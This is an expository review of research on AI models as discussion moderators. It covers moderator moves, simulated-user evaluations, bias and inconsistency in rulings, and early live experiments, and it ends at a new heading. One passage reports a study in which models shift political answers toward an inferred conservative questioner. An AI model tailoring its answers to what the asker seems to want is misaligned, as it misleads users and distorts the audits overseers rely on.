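Once a moderator decides to speak, it has to choose what to say and to whom. At the street meeting, it could restate Ana's point, ask Ben a question, sum up the disagreement, remind everyone of the rule, invite Cem to speak or warn someone. Researchers know little about which of these would calm people down. Most tests of what models say have used people playing a role, people reading the messages afterwards, or other models simulating people.

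### The moves open to a moderator

Chen, Frermann and Lau (2024), in *WHoW*, classify every sentence a moderator speaks by why the moderator says it, how it works and who it addresses. The reason can be informational (getting or giving relevant information), coordinative (keeping to the rules, the plan or the time) or social (dealing with feelings and relationships), and one sentence can have several reasons. For the "how", each sentence counts as one of six acts. The researchers applied the scheme to 108 televised debates from Intelligence Squared and to 88 episodes of a US radio panel show:

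| Act | Example at the street meeting | Share in TV debates | Share in radio panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing: asking someone for a response | "Cem, what did you want to say?" | 22% | 30% |
| Confronting: asking one person to respond to another | "Ben, which part of Ana's plan do you object to?" | 11% | 3% |
| Instruction: telling someone to do or stop something | "Please don't label each other." | 36% | 10% |
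| Interpretation: clarifying, restating or summarising | "Ana wants the street closed, and Ben wants it open." | 5% | 2% |
| Supplement: adding information | "The council votes on this in May." | 12% | 41% |
| Utility: greetings and anything else | "Thank you, Ana." | 14% | 13% |

A warning is an instruction, and a reminder of the rule can be one too, or a supplement if it only explains the rule. The person addressed matters as much as the act. "Cem, what did you want to say?" and "Ben, what did you mean by that?" are both probing, but only the first gives a turn to someone who has been waiting. The debate moderators addressed someone other than the last speaker in about 59% of their turns.

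GPT-4o assigned the labels behind these percentages. Its labels broadly matched human ones except for instructions and supplements, so the shares for those two acts are rough. The two programmes still clearly differ. An AI moderator that used 41% of its sentences to add information would fit in on the radio panel, but in a debate it would seem to be taking part in the argument.

A designer would need finer categories for a particular setting. *Moderation Matters* (2025) gives the example of discussions about proposed regulations, where probing divides into asking for more information, asking for possible solutions and asking open-ended questions.

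The scheme is a useful list of options, but these programmes contain few examples of how to calm a quarrel. Only 12% of the debate moderators' sentences and 16% of the panel moderators' had a social motive, and most of those were greetings and similar remarks.

### Two replies to Ana and Ben

Suppose the moderator steps in just after Ana says "people like you never care". It could give a warning:

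"Ana, please don't label other people. You can be as critical as you like of their arguments."

This is short, applies the rule exactly and protects Ben. But because Ben's remarks didn't break the rule, it singles out Ana just after he has mocked her. She and her supporters may conclude that the moderator is on Ben's side. Telling Ben to stop joking about her would look more balanced, but it would enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and Cem would still be waiting.

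The moderator could instead try to redirect the conversation:

"Ana, it sounds as if you feel nobody is taking the plan seriously. Ben, what worries you most about closing the street? Cem, I'd like to hear from you next."

This might uncover a practical problem, such as deliveries, that the group could solve. But the moderator is also guessing at Ana's feelings, and she may find the guess wrong or patronising. Ben may notice that the moderator did not address a remark against him, and Cem has to wait while Ben, who has already spoken a lot, gets another turn.

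Reminding the whole group of the rule and then calling on Cem would avoid some of these problems, but people can easily ignore a reminder that isn't addressed to them.

### People playing the offender

Cho and colleagues tested messages of this kind on people in 2023. They took 20 heated threads from Reddit and asked 28 crowd workers to play the person who wrote the controversial comment. The moderator replied to that comment, and the two took turns until each had written three messages. The worker then rated, from 0 to 4, how specific and fair the moderator had been, and how much more cooperative and respectful it had made them.

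Three of the moderators were GPT-4 with different prompts. The first had only an instruction to moderate. The second had to use nonviolent communication, a method that encourages people to listen and empathise. The third had to ask Socratic questions, which therapists use to get people to examine their own beliefs. The other two moderators used an older dialogue model trained to encourage considerate behaviour.

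All three versions of GPT-4 did better than the older model, and the Socratic one scored highest on every rating. Its lead over all the other moderators was statistically significant in the ratings for specificity and fairness, but not in those for making people more cooperative or respectful. GPT-4 could give people specific, fair feedback, but it was much less clear that the feedback changed how they behaved.

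Other workers read the finished conversations as observers. They gave similar ratings for specificity and fairness, but significantly lower ones for cooperation and respect when GPT-4 was the moderator. The researchers concluded that a person's written replies don't show how much the moderator has influenced them. Alternatively, the role-players may have overestimated the change, because they were describing the reactions of characters they had been asked to play. Those who liked their character tended to report more change.

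In a public argument, the observers' view matters too. If Ana privately feels calmer but her next comment sounds just as angry, Ben has no reason to soften. The experiment couldn't show how someone like Ben would react, or whether a moderator could be fair to two people at once, because each conversation involved only the moderator and one offender.

The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the survey to see whether it could replace the human raters. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.37 to 0.60, but it scored the older dialogue model too highly and couldn't reliably rank moderators of similar quality.

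### High marks for well-written messages

People can also rate a message highly merely because it sounds good. Jundi and colleagues had people rate replies to comments on Regulation Room, some written by its professional moderators and some by Meta's Llama 3. The replies were meant to improve a comment or bring in other people, not to deal with hostility. When people rated the replies one at a time, Llama 3's averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 for the professionals'.

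Llama 3's lead disappeared when people saw both replies to the same comment. They chose the professional's 43% of the time and Llama 3's 41%, and mostly called both good in the remaining cases. Llama 3's replies were about 37% longer, which may have made them seem more thorough. Overall ratings of the professionals' replies were more closely tied to whether the reply dealt with a problem in the comment than ratings of Llama 3's were. People may therefore have given Llama 3 some of its high ratings more for a clear, friendly style than for useful content.

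*From Moderation to Mediation*, released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, used a model to grade messages written in response to real arguments. The researchers collected 737 Reddit threads on subjects from gaming to religion, each with two main opponents. Twelve models did two tasks. For "judgment", they identified unfair claims, emotional triggers and the points where the argument escalated. For "steering", they wrote a message to calm the argument.

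Three large models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, each proposed five to ten marking criteria for every thread. GPT-4.1 merged their lists, and three trained people checked and edited the result. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, then gave each answer a mark out of 10. The overall averages ranged from 7.81 to 8.41. These are the averages across the six subject areas for five of the models:

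| Model | Judgment | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 8.31 | 8.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.38 | 8.27 |
| GPT-5 | 8.12 | 8.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.23 | 8.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.85 | 7.81 |

The commercial models generally scored higher than the open ones, but the differences were small. GPT-5 tied overall with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Llama 3 8B's scores probably missed a difference in quality between the two, though they may be equally good mediators. All twelve models got their lowest steering scores on quarrels about religion.

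A mark of 8 is also hard to interpret, because the same judge didn't mark messages by human mediators. The researchers compared human and model messages only on style. The models' messages were much longer, denser and harder to read. Human mediators asked more questions and addressed people as "you" more often, while the models used fewer hostile words. The human messages came from a different collection of threads, so some of these differences may be due to the quarrels rather than the mediators. Still, a long, formal paragraph would suit a slow forum better than a live chat in which Ana and Ben are already typing their next replies.

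The researchers also had a model write what the users might say after reading the message. They report that mediation reduced toxicity, but their published figures cover only the six open models and don't include results for the same threads without a mediator. Readers therefore can't tell how large the reduction was.

### Arguments between simulated people

Simulation appeals to researchers because it is cheap. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) estimate in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* that their experiments would have cost about $16,800 with human participants, compared with about $10 using only small models on one ordinary computer. They first released the study in March 2025 and changed some of its findings in an April 2026 revision.

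In the revised version, a single model plays everyone in a discussion, including the facilitator. The researchers used six open models in turn. Each participant had an invented background and a 30% chance of being a troll, who tries to provoke the others. The discussions started with real comments from heated Reddit threads. The researchers compared four conditions:

- no facilitator;
- a facilitator told little more than to keep the discussion civil;
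- a facilitator given a summary of Regulation Room's guidelines for human moderators;
- a facilitator told to act as a guide, without giving opinions or making decisions.

Without a facilitator, participants' comments averaged about 0.184 for toxicity on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.030 lower with the basic instruction, 0.032 lower with the guidelines and 0.040 lower with the guiding approach. All three reductions were small, and the gaps between them are too small to show which set of instructions was best. With the guiding approach, toxicity also fell very slightly over the course of a discussion instead of rising gradually.

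The researchers also measured the toxicity of the next comment by the person who had prompted an intervention. The two detailed sets of instructions made no significant difference compared with the basic one. The researchers suggest that a facilitator's strategy influences the whole discussion more than the individual it responds to. The strategies may also have had similar effects, especially since the facilitators spoke at almost every opportunity, whatever their instructions.

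The simulated participants ignored the trolls when given ordinary instructions, so the researchers added a prompt telling participants to respond to provocation. The amount of hostility the facilitators faced therefore depended partly on the wording of that prompt.

In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti compared a standard warning with personalised messages. They ran each simulation once without moderation, then repeated it with each type of moderation, keeping everything else the same. An uncensored model with about 10 billion parameters played 30 users, whose backgrounds and personalities were based on survey and Reddit data.

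When a user's post scored above 0.6 for toxicity, the program added a message from the moderator to that user's memory, where it could influence later posts. The standard warning was the same for everyone. The personalised messages were based on the user's profile and post, and their tone was either empathetic, authoritative or "neutral", which meant the model could choose the tone.

The neutral version worked best. It reduced total toxicity by 8% to 11% in four of the five simulations and made no difference in the fifth. Three of those four reductions met only a loose standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1). The standard warning had mixed results, and toxicity rose by 4% or 5% in two simulations.

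This is some evidence for adapting a message to the person and the remark, but the setting favoured personalisation. The model writing the messages had access to each user's personality scores, income, education and political leaning. A moderator at the street meeting would usually have little information about Ben beyond what he had just said.

The researchers also tested bans. The strictest policy, which banned users after their second toxic post, cut total toxicity by roughly half but also removed 45% of all posts, many of them harmless. Total toxicity is the sum of every post's score, so removing posts at random would also have lowered it, and the drop doesn't mean that the remaining users became half as hostile.

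### Whether simulated people react like real ones

The simulated user receives the moderator's message as part of a prompt, and developers train models to follow instructions in prompts. A simulated Ana might stop labelling people simply because its prompt includes an instruction to stop, while the real Ana might feel humiliated and leave, or post something worse. Fidone and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare simulated responses to moderation with real ones.

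Tests in customer service suggest that simulated people can be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models playing customers with 451 people given the same tasks. The models were more cooperative and showed less realistic frustration. When the customer-service agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. They also gave more generous ratings than people did, and GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher by 18% of the rating scale. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

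*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns, but only 19.9% of real users'. Telling the models that play the users to be less polite can bring some results closer to those with people. Overly polite simulated users could make a moderator look better than it is by calming down too easily and rating it too highly. Neither study involved people quarrelling with each other, so the size of the error in a heated debate is unknown.

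Some newer models are more argumentative than people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) studied how users respond when a chatbot challenges or endorses their stated opinion. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Claude Opus 5.5, playing the same kinds of users, pushed back after 43.4% and 23.6%, though it was more sensitive than GPT-6 Luna to whether the chatbot agreed with the user.

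GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both challenges and endorsements. It mostly objected when the chatbot's position seemed wrong, even if that meant correcting the opinion of the user it was playing. A simulated Ben with this tendency might dispute a moderator's mistake about delivery times but accept an unfair warning, while the real Ben might do the opposite. Huang also used a model to decide which replies counted as pushback, and the conversations were with a chatbot, not a moderator. The results are still a good reason to check each simulator against real people before trusting it.

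Models used for several jobs at once may also share the same bias about what calms people down. Suppose they are all biased towards long, sympathetic messages. They would put sympathy in the marking criteria, write a sympathetic paragraph, give it a high mark and then reply to it calmly when playing Ana. People checking the criteria, as in the flame-war study, would remove unreasonable ones but might keep a plausible one that is wrong.

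Tsirmpas and colleagues recommend simulations as cheap pilot tests to find problems before involving people. Simulations work well for exposing faults in the moderator's behaviour, such as speaking after every comment. They are much less useful for deciding whether to warn Ana or ask Ben a question, because that choice depends on how real people would react.

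## Biased and inconsistent rulings

Ana might accept a warning she dislikes if she believes Ben would have got the same one. She could be wrong because the moderator is biased against her, or because its rulings are inconsistent and she was unlucky. An operator has to measure bias and inconsistency separately, since a moderator can have one without the other.

### Counting wrongful interruptions

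Suppose Ana and Ben each make 40 acceptable remarks in a debate, and the moderator wrongly interrupts Ana six times and Ben twice. Its false positive rate is 15% (6/40) for Ana and 5% (2/40) for Ben, so it is three times as likely to interrupt an acceptable remark from Ana as one from Ben.

Eight mistakes are too few to prove bias. If they had fallen at random among the 80 acceptable remarks, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen about a quarter of the time. If the error rates stayed the same over 400 remarks from each side, such an uneven split would be very unlikely to occur by chance. An operator therefore needs records from many debates to test for bias.

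Counting all interruptions, right and wrong, can hide a moderator's bias. Suppose Ana makes four personal attacks, Ben makes eight, and the moderator stops all twelve. It also interrupts Ana six times by mistake and Ben twice. Each has been interrupted ten times, which looks even, but a moderator that made no mistakes would have interrupted Ana four times and Ben eight.

Equal numbers of rulings against each side indicate fairness only if both sides break the rules equally often, and research on political hostility gives no general reason to expect that. "F*** You Biden" (2026), a study of hostility between US party supporters on X, cites mixed findings. An analysis of nine countries found that people were more toxic to opponents than to allies, with no consistent difference between left and right. In Twitter discussions from 2020, both Democrats and Republicans tended to be more toxic when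 replying to the other party, but the difference was larger for Democrats.

Equal false positive rates aren't enough either. A moderator that wrongly interrupts each debater 5% of the time but overlooks half of Ben's attacks is still unfair to Ana. And if the person labelling the remarks objects to sarcasm more than jokes, the measurement itself will favour Ben.

### Swapping names and repeating the question

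A swap test changes only the speaker, or the group or side a remark names, and checks whether the ruling changes. It can reveal unequal treatment even when people disagree about the right ruling. If a moderator rules that "people like you never care" is an attack when Ana says it to Ben, it should usually rule the same way when Ben says it to Ana.

Where researchers do have correct labels, they can also measure which group the mistakes hurt. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, do this by putting different groups into identical sentences:

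excess error for a group = average over all sentences of (error for that group − average error for the other groups)

A wrong ruling counts as 1 and a right one as 0. An excess of 5 percentage points means the model gets five more sentences in every hundred wrong when the sentences name that group.

Some swaps change more than the name, as with the bollard joke or a reclaimed slur. Political arguments are even harder to swap cleanly, because replacing "close the street" with "open the street" changes the argument as well as the side.

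An operator can test for inconsistent rulings by sending the model the same transcript several times and comparing its rulings. This test can't detect bias, since a moderator that always warns one debater and never the other would pass it.

### Approval from both sides

A moderator also sums up arguments and answers questions, and there may be no single correct way to do either. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval for these cases. Under this standard, the best answer is one that the same percentage of people on each side say fairly includes their view, with that percentage as high as possible.

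Suppose the moderator could give any of four summaries of the street debate. The approval figures are invented:

| Summary | Ana's supporters | Ben's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ana's case | 80% | 40% |
| Only Ben's case | 40% | 80% |
| A paragraph for each side | 65% | 65% |
| "People have different views" | 50% | 50% |

Both sides like the last summary equally, but they both prefer the third. The first three are on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other summary on the list would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Maximum equal approval picks the most evenly liked option on that frontier, which here is the third.

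Stray argues that a neutral AI need not leave everyone's opinions unchanged. A system trained to keep opinions fixed would try to stop people from changing their minds, and might hide a good argument or even lie. If Ana has strong evidence that the closure would prevent accidents, a fair summary might persuade some of Ben's supporters. A shift in opinion therefore doesn't prove that the moderator was unfair, which complicates any test for outcome steering.

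Stray, Yang and colleagues tested the standard on 20 divisive US issues, such as abortion and gun control (*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 2026). They took 200 neutral to highly charged questions from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

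On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. An answer with a short paragraph for each side came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, its approval was less than 10% lower than that of an answer that took only the rater's side. But on abortion it lost 26% among conservatives, and the researchers attribute such large losses to people who objected to hearing the other side at all.

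The standard works less well for enforcing rules. Ana's supporters may disapprove of a warning even when she deserved it, and Ben's may approve even when she didn't. The standard also isn't meant for purely factual disputes, such as the date of the council's vote. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. Approval ratings at least give an operator something to measure, and they let people who disagree with one another do the judging.

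### Attacks on different groups

Wang and Song's identity-swap study shows that a model can be accurate overall yet protect some groups less than others. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a standard test for hate speech detectors. Each template had a version for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026 they tested four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

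On the full HateCheck test, all four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on acceptable sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, while MiniMax missed only two hateful sentences about women. In 2021, other researchers found the same weakness in older classifiers.

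The models' explanations suggest why they made these errors. Hy4 read "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one individual, but treated the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. A similar contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. Ana's "people like you never care" could also be aimed at one person or a group, and a moderator shouldn't interpret such remarks differently when they are about women. The explanations may not reveal how a model reached its ruling, but they do show participants an unequal standard.

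GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of acceptable statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. In Wang and Song's swap test, which compared only sentences identical except for the group named, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Much of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups, so that part of the gap reflected differences in the test sentences rather than in how the model treated people.

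MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, and this affected all groups about equally. A moderator with this weakness might warn Cem for saying, "Calling people idiots is out of order, Ben."

Commercial services have made similar mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five moderation services from OpenAI, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too much counter-speech and too many posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, but missed too much hate speech that avoided slurs and group names, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. A service could therefore flag someone's harmless post but miss a veiled insult against them. OpenAI's and Amazon's services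 did slightly better than the rest. The audit gives dates for only two models, both from 2023, so newer versions may behave differently.

Human moderators aren't a neutral benchmark. The audit cites research showing that stereotypes affect human moderators' decisions and that models trained on those decisions pick up the bias. Other research has found that platforms are more likely to remove posts by conservatives, transgender users and Black users. Removal counts alone don't prove bias, just as equal interruptions don't prove fairness, and these findings come from different posts and platforms, so they can't show whether people or current models are more biased.

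### Favouring the stronger party

One side in a debate may have more power than the other. If a council official joined the street meeting, she could quote regulations, use technical terms and write at length, while Cem might have only his own experience of the bus stop to draw on.

*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences affect human moderators. The researchers took real disputes between consumers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform, and recruited 50 people to judge them, half of whom worked alone. They added various signs of power to one party's statement and checked whether the judgements changed.

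The people working alone leaned slightly towards merchants at first, but the preference was not statistically significant. Five of the additions moved support further towards the merchant: a reference to platform rules, a threat, an offer or request for compensation, expert language, and a longer statement. Compensation produced the largest increase in the share who chose "support the merchant", at 15.5 percentage points.

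The first three additions helped the merchant, whichever party's statement contained them. One participant thought a threat from a consumer was just emotional, but the same kind of threat from a merchant was normal or official. Others read the merchant's compensation offers as sincere and the consumer's requests as opportunistic. Some of these judgements may be reasonable, since an offer to pay is different from a demand for money. The study had no correct verdicts for the disputes, so it can show that the additions changed people's minds but not that every change was a mistake.

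The other half of the participants also saw advice labelled as coming from AI. The researchers had prepared it in advance from human moderators' judgements, so the experiment tested the influence of the advice and its label, not the fairness of a model. The advice weakened the effects of threats, compensation, expert language and length. But with the advice, references to platform rules helped the merchant more, and citing an outside authority also helped, though it had no significant effect on people working alone. Some participants assumed that the AI had checked the sources.

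Advice that pointed out problems in the opposing party's case moved support towards consumers, while advice that gave reasons on both sides had no significant effect. An AI assistant could therefore help a human chairperson resist a confident official, or it could make the official's citations look more reliable than they are.

### Left and right

Most tests of political bias examine the answers that models write. In the study by Stray and colleagues, four of five leading models got more approval from the liberal side when they answered without special instructions. These are the average scores across all 20 issues:

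| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's scores were nearly equal, but only because its leanings on different issues cancelled out. For example, it leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. Its overall approval was also lower than the two-sided answer's. All the models tended to score lower on politically charged questions, which is a concern for a moderator that works mainly in heated discussions.

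These results matter most for summaries. A model that writes answers liberals prefer might still apply a rule on insults evenly, so researchers have to test that separately. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this by having six models judge whether posts and memes were harmful while playing people with extreme political views. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but models with different personas flagged different material. On a task about political targets, they tended to defend their assigned side and play down harmful attacks on the other. The ideological divisions were clearer in larger models.

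An operator probably wouldn't tell a moderator to play an extremist, but a prompt such as "you are an experienced environmental campaigner" might seem harmless for a meeting about cars, and it could make the moderator less fair to Ben. The experiment shows that prompts can introduce political bias, but not how much bias the same models have without a persona.

Models may also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that all six models it tested moved noticeably to the right when told that the questioner was a conservative Republican. A left-leaning cue had much less effect. The models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right. Ordinary tests may therefore partly measure a model's guess about what the researcher wants to hear. The study covered political questions, not moderation,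 but an operator could easily include the organisers' political affiliation in a swap test.

### Who speaks last

Early evidence on the effects of order and wording comes from models judging who won a debate. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge written debates from debate.org, counting the side with more audience votes as the correct winner. GPT-3.5 matched the audience in 82% of 1,500 debates and GPT-4 in 86%. Two of the researchers matched it in 77% and 79% of a sample of 75.

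The researchers then built a balanced set in which each side won half the time, whether it spoke first or last. GPT-3.5 named the side in favour of the motion as the winner in 61% of debates when that side spoke last, but in 33% when the opponents did. It also favoured whichever possible winner the prompt listed second.

Even the labels for the two sides affected GPT-3.5's rulings. It chose the side in favour 47% of the time when the prompt called the sides A and B, but only 24% of the time when it called them 1 and −1. Asking GPT-3.5 to name the loser instead of the winner cut its accuracy from 82% to 38%. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%, but it had similar biases overall.

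Randomising the labels and their order only partly removed the bias. GPT-3.5 still favoured the side supporting the motion, while GPT-4's remaining bias was weaker. The randomisation also did not change the order of the speeches, and reordering a real debate afterwards would make the replies meaningless.

The human audience may have had a similar bias. In the original debates, the side that spoke last won the vote 68% of the time. Speaking last may be a real advantage, because the other side can't reply, or it may sway voters more than it should. A model that agrees with the audience might therefore have the same bias. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changing the order of the two statements had no significant effect on people's judgements, but each dispute was much shorter than a debate.

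GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the bias is in current models, though the tests are easy to repeat. An AI moderator rarely has to name a winner, but it could give the last speaker too much space in a summary or treat the latest insult as the start of the quarrel.

### Rewording the rule

Later work found that the wording of a policy can change individual rulings even when overall accuracy stays the same. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge requests for music playlists from a set of 2,115 that moderators had labelled. They rewrote the policy in several ways while trying to keep its meaning.

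A version of the prompt with different punctuation was right 78.90% of the time, and a more concise version 78.97%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the two versions produced different rulings on some of the same requests, and their accuracy differed from one category to another. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often two prompts disagree. Two prompts that each get 79 out of 100 remarks right could agree on all 100, or disagree on 42 if they make their 21 mistakes on different remarks.

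Layout also mattered: accuracy was highest with a policy that used bullet points and sections, and lowest with a wordy one. If the street meeting's organisers tidied up their rule between sessions without meaning to change it, Ana could get a warning for a remark that was acceptable the week before, and they would struggle to explain why.

Changing the question itself has a larger effect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on comments that human raters had judged free of hate speech. When asked about toxicity, Haiku flagged 33% of the comments from Reddit and 38% of those from the social network Gab. When asked about hate speech, it flagged 6% and 13%. Many of the extra flags may be correct, since toxicity is the broader category. But if an operator asks about toxicity when they mean hate speech, the moderator could interrupt several times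 as many people.

### Different models, different rulings

An operator's choice of model can matter as much as the wording of the policy. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of them hateful, about 125 groups. Each group appeared in the same hateful sentences, so the researchers could compare both the groups and the systems. These are six systems' average hate scores, from 0 to 1, for attacks on two of the groups:

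| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Scores differ between rows partly because each developer defines them differently. For example, Mistral's service appears to flag text above 0.63, and OpenAI's above about 0.40. The differences within a row are more informative. Mistral's service scored attacks on the two groups almost equally, while OpenAI's scored attacks on Christians nearly twice as high as attacks on the other group.

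All six systems gave higher scores to attacks on Christians, which doesn't fit a simple bias in favour of liberals but doesn't rule out political bias either. Hate speech rules usually protect religion but often don't protect political ideology, and the systems may have been applying that distinction.

The systems also disagreed about praise. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about "alt-right members" an average score of 0.96, while GPT-4o gave them 0. Mistral's service seems to have reacted to the group and GPT-4o to the wording. Either could be a deliberate policy, but a debate moderator that reacted to the group would stop people from defending an unpopular one, however politely.

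The general-purpose models gave yes-or-no rulings as well as scores, and the score at which they switched from no to yes depended on the group attacked. For example, Mistral Large flagged attacks on Christians or "woke people" at a score of about 0.4, but attacks on Asians only at about 0.5. A fixed threshold, like those of the dedicated services, avoids this inconsistency but does not correct unequal scores between groups.

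The study tested seven systems, all from 2025 or earlier, on artificial sentences such as "all [group] are...", which are simpler than real arguments. It still shows why a platform that changes its model should repeat its fairness tests, even if the new model is more accurate.

### Asking the same question again

Newer models are very accurate on simple questions, but less so if they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper estimated that these five would, on average, get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row, for 86% of the groups.

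Repeated use magnifies small error rates. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six trials, its accuracy on a single try is 83%. But if someone picks four of those six trials at random, the chance that all four are correct is only 5/15, or 33%.

The best models got 16 answers in a row right much more often than their single-try accuracy might suggest. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would do this only 61% of the time, but the mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. A moderator with this pattern would rule consistently on most remarks and unpredictably on a few.

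The test wasn't about moderation, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a text-based moderator doesn't need. Only 12 questions were about implied meaning, including obvious sarcasm. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the results probably overstate the problem for ordinary easy questions. But rulings on remarks like Ana's may be less stable, because such remarks are much more ambiguous than anything in the test.

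People answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, so they were less accurate than the best models were on the whole set. But each person answered a question only once, so the study can't show whether a human would be more consistent than a model. A tired chairperson may well rule differently at the end of a long meeting.

### Testing the remedies

Giving a model a clearer definition of hate speech may not make its rulings more equal. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. A definition can also weaken protection for groups it omits. HateCheck's doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points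 when the definition was added. In several cases, the model's output included the explanation that immigrants weren't on the list.

Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to reduce differences between groups. This works best when the models make different mistakes. In Wang and Song's test, all four models were wrong about the same 26 items, so a majority vote would have been wrong about them too. That is 9.5 times as many items as independent errors would produce.

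Most of these shared errors came from how HateCheck defines hate speech. In 24 of the 26 cases, the models flagged abuse such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck doesn't count because it targets no protected group. A debate moderator should stop that remark, so the models' agreement would be useful there. Combining models might also reduce the gap for women, since MiniMax caught nearly all the sentences that Hy4 missed. But Wang and Song didn't test such a panel, and the panel that judged Bangla memes did worse than one of its members.

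A moderator could instead send its least confident rulings to a human. Confidence was a good guide to which rulings were wrong for GLM and DeepSeek, but a poor one for MiniMax, which reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its mistakes. Confidence also didn't help with the bias against women, because the models were about equally confident in their mistakes about each group.

Palla and colleagues recommend testing several versions of a policy before using it and logging every change to the prompt. The log would let the organisers check whether a change in punctuation explains why Ana got a warning this week, though it wouldn't make any ruling fairer. For the tests, they could take 200 remarks from past meetings and try each with the original names and with the names swapped, under three wordings of the rule, running each combination four times. A program could collect the resulting 4,800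 rulings without interrupting anyone. If the ruling on a remark changes with the names, the wording or the repeat, a person should decide it.

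## Experiments with real groups

An AI moderator can treat participants alike without improving their discussion, so researchers also test whether it helps. They put it into live conversations and compare the results with those of groups that had no moderator. They have measured whether people decide correctly, whether they agree, who speaks, how they feel afterwards and whether hostile people become less hostile. When one of these improved, the others often did not change.

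Early experiments used simpler tools. In 2021, Soomin Kim and colleagues tested a chatbot that structured group debates, for example by having participants take turns. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as a sign that chatbots can usefully organise a debate.

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues published an experiment in the journal PNAS in which people who disagreed about gun control chatted online. At intervals, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, suggested a more empathetic way for someone to make the same argument, but it didn't speak in the conversation itself. The Decoder reports that people accepted 1,798 of its 2,742 suggestions, in chats that averaged twelve messages. According to Nautilus, the tool made the discussions more civil. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025)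 adds that people thought better of the conversations and became more willing to grant their opponents an equal right to speak. Such a tool could have helped Ana reword "people like you never care" before Ben saw it, but it wouldn't have ended Cem's wait.

### Decisions with a right answer

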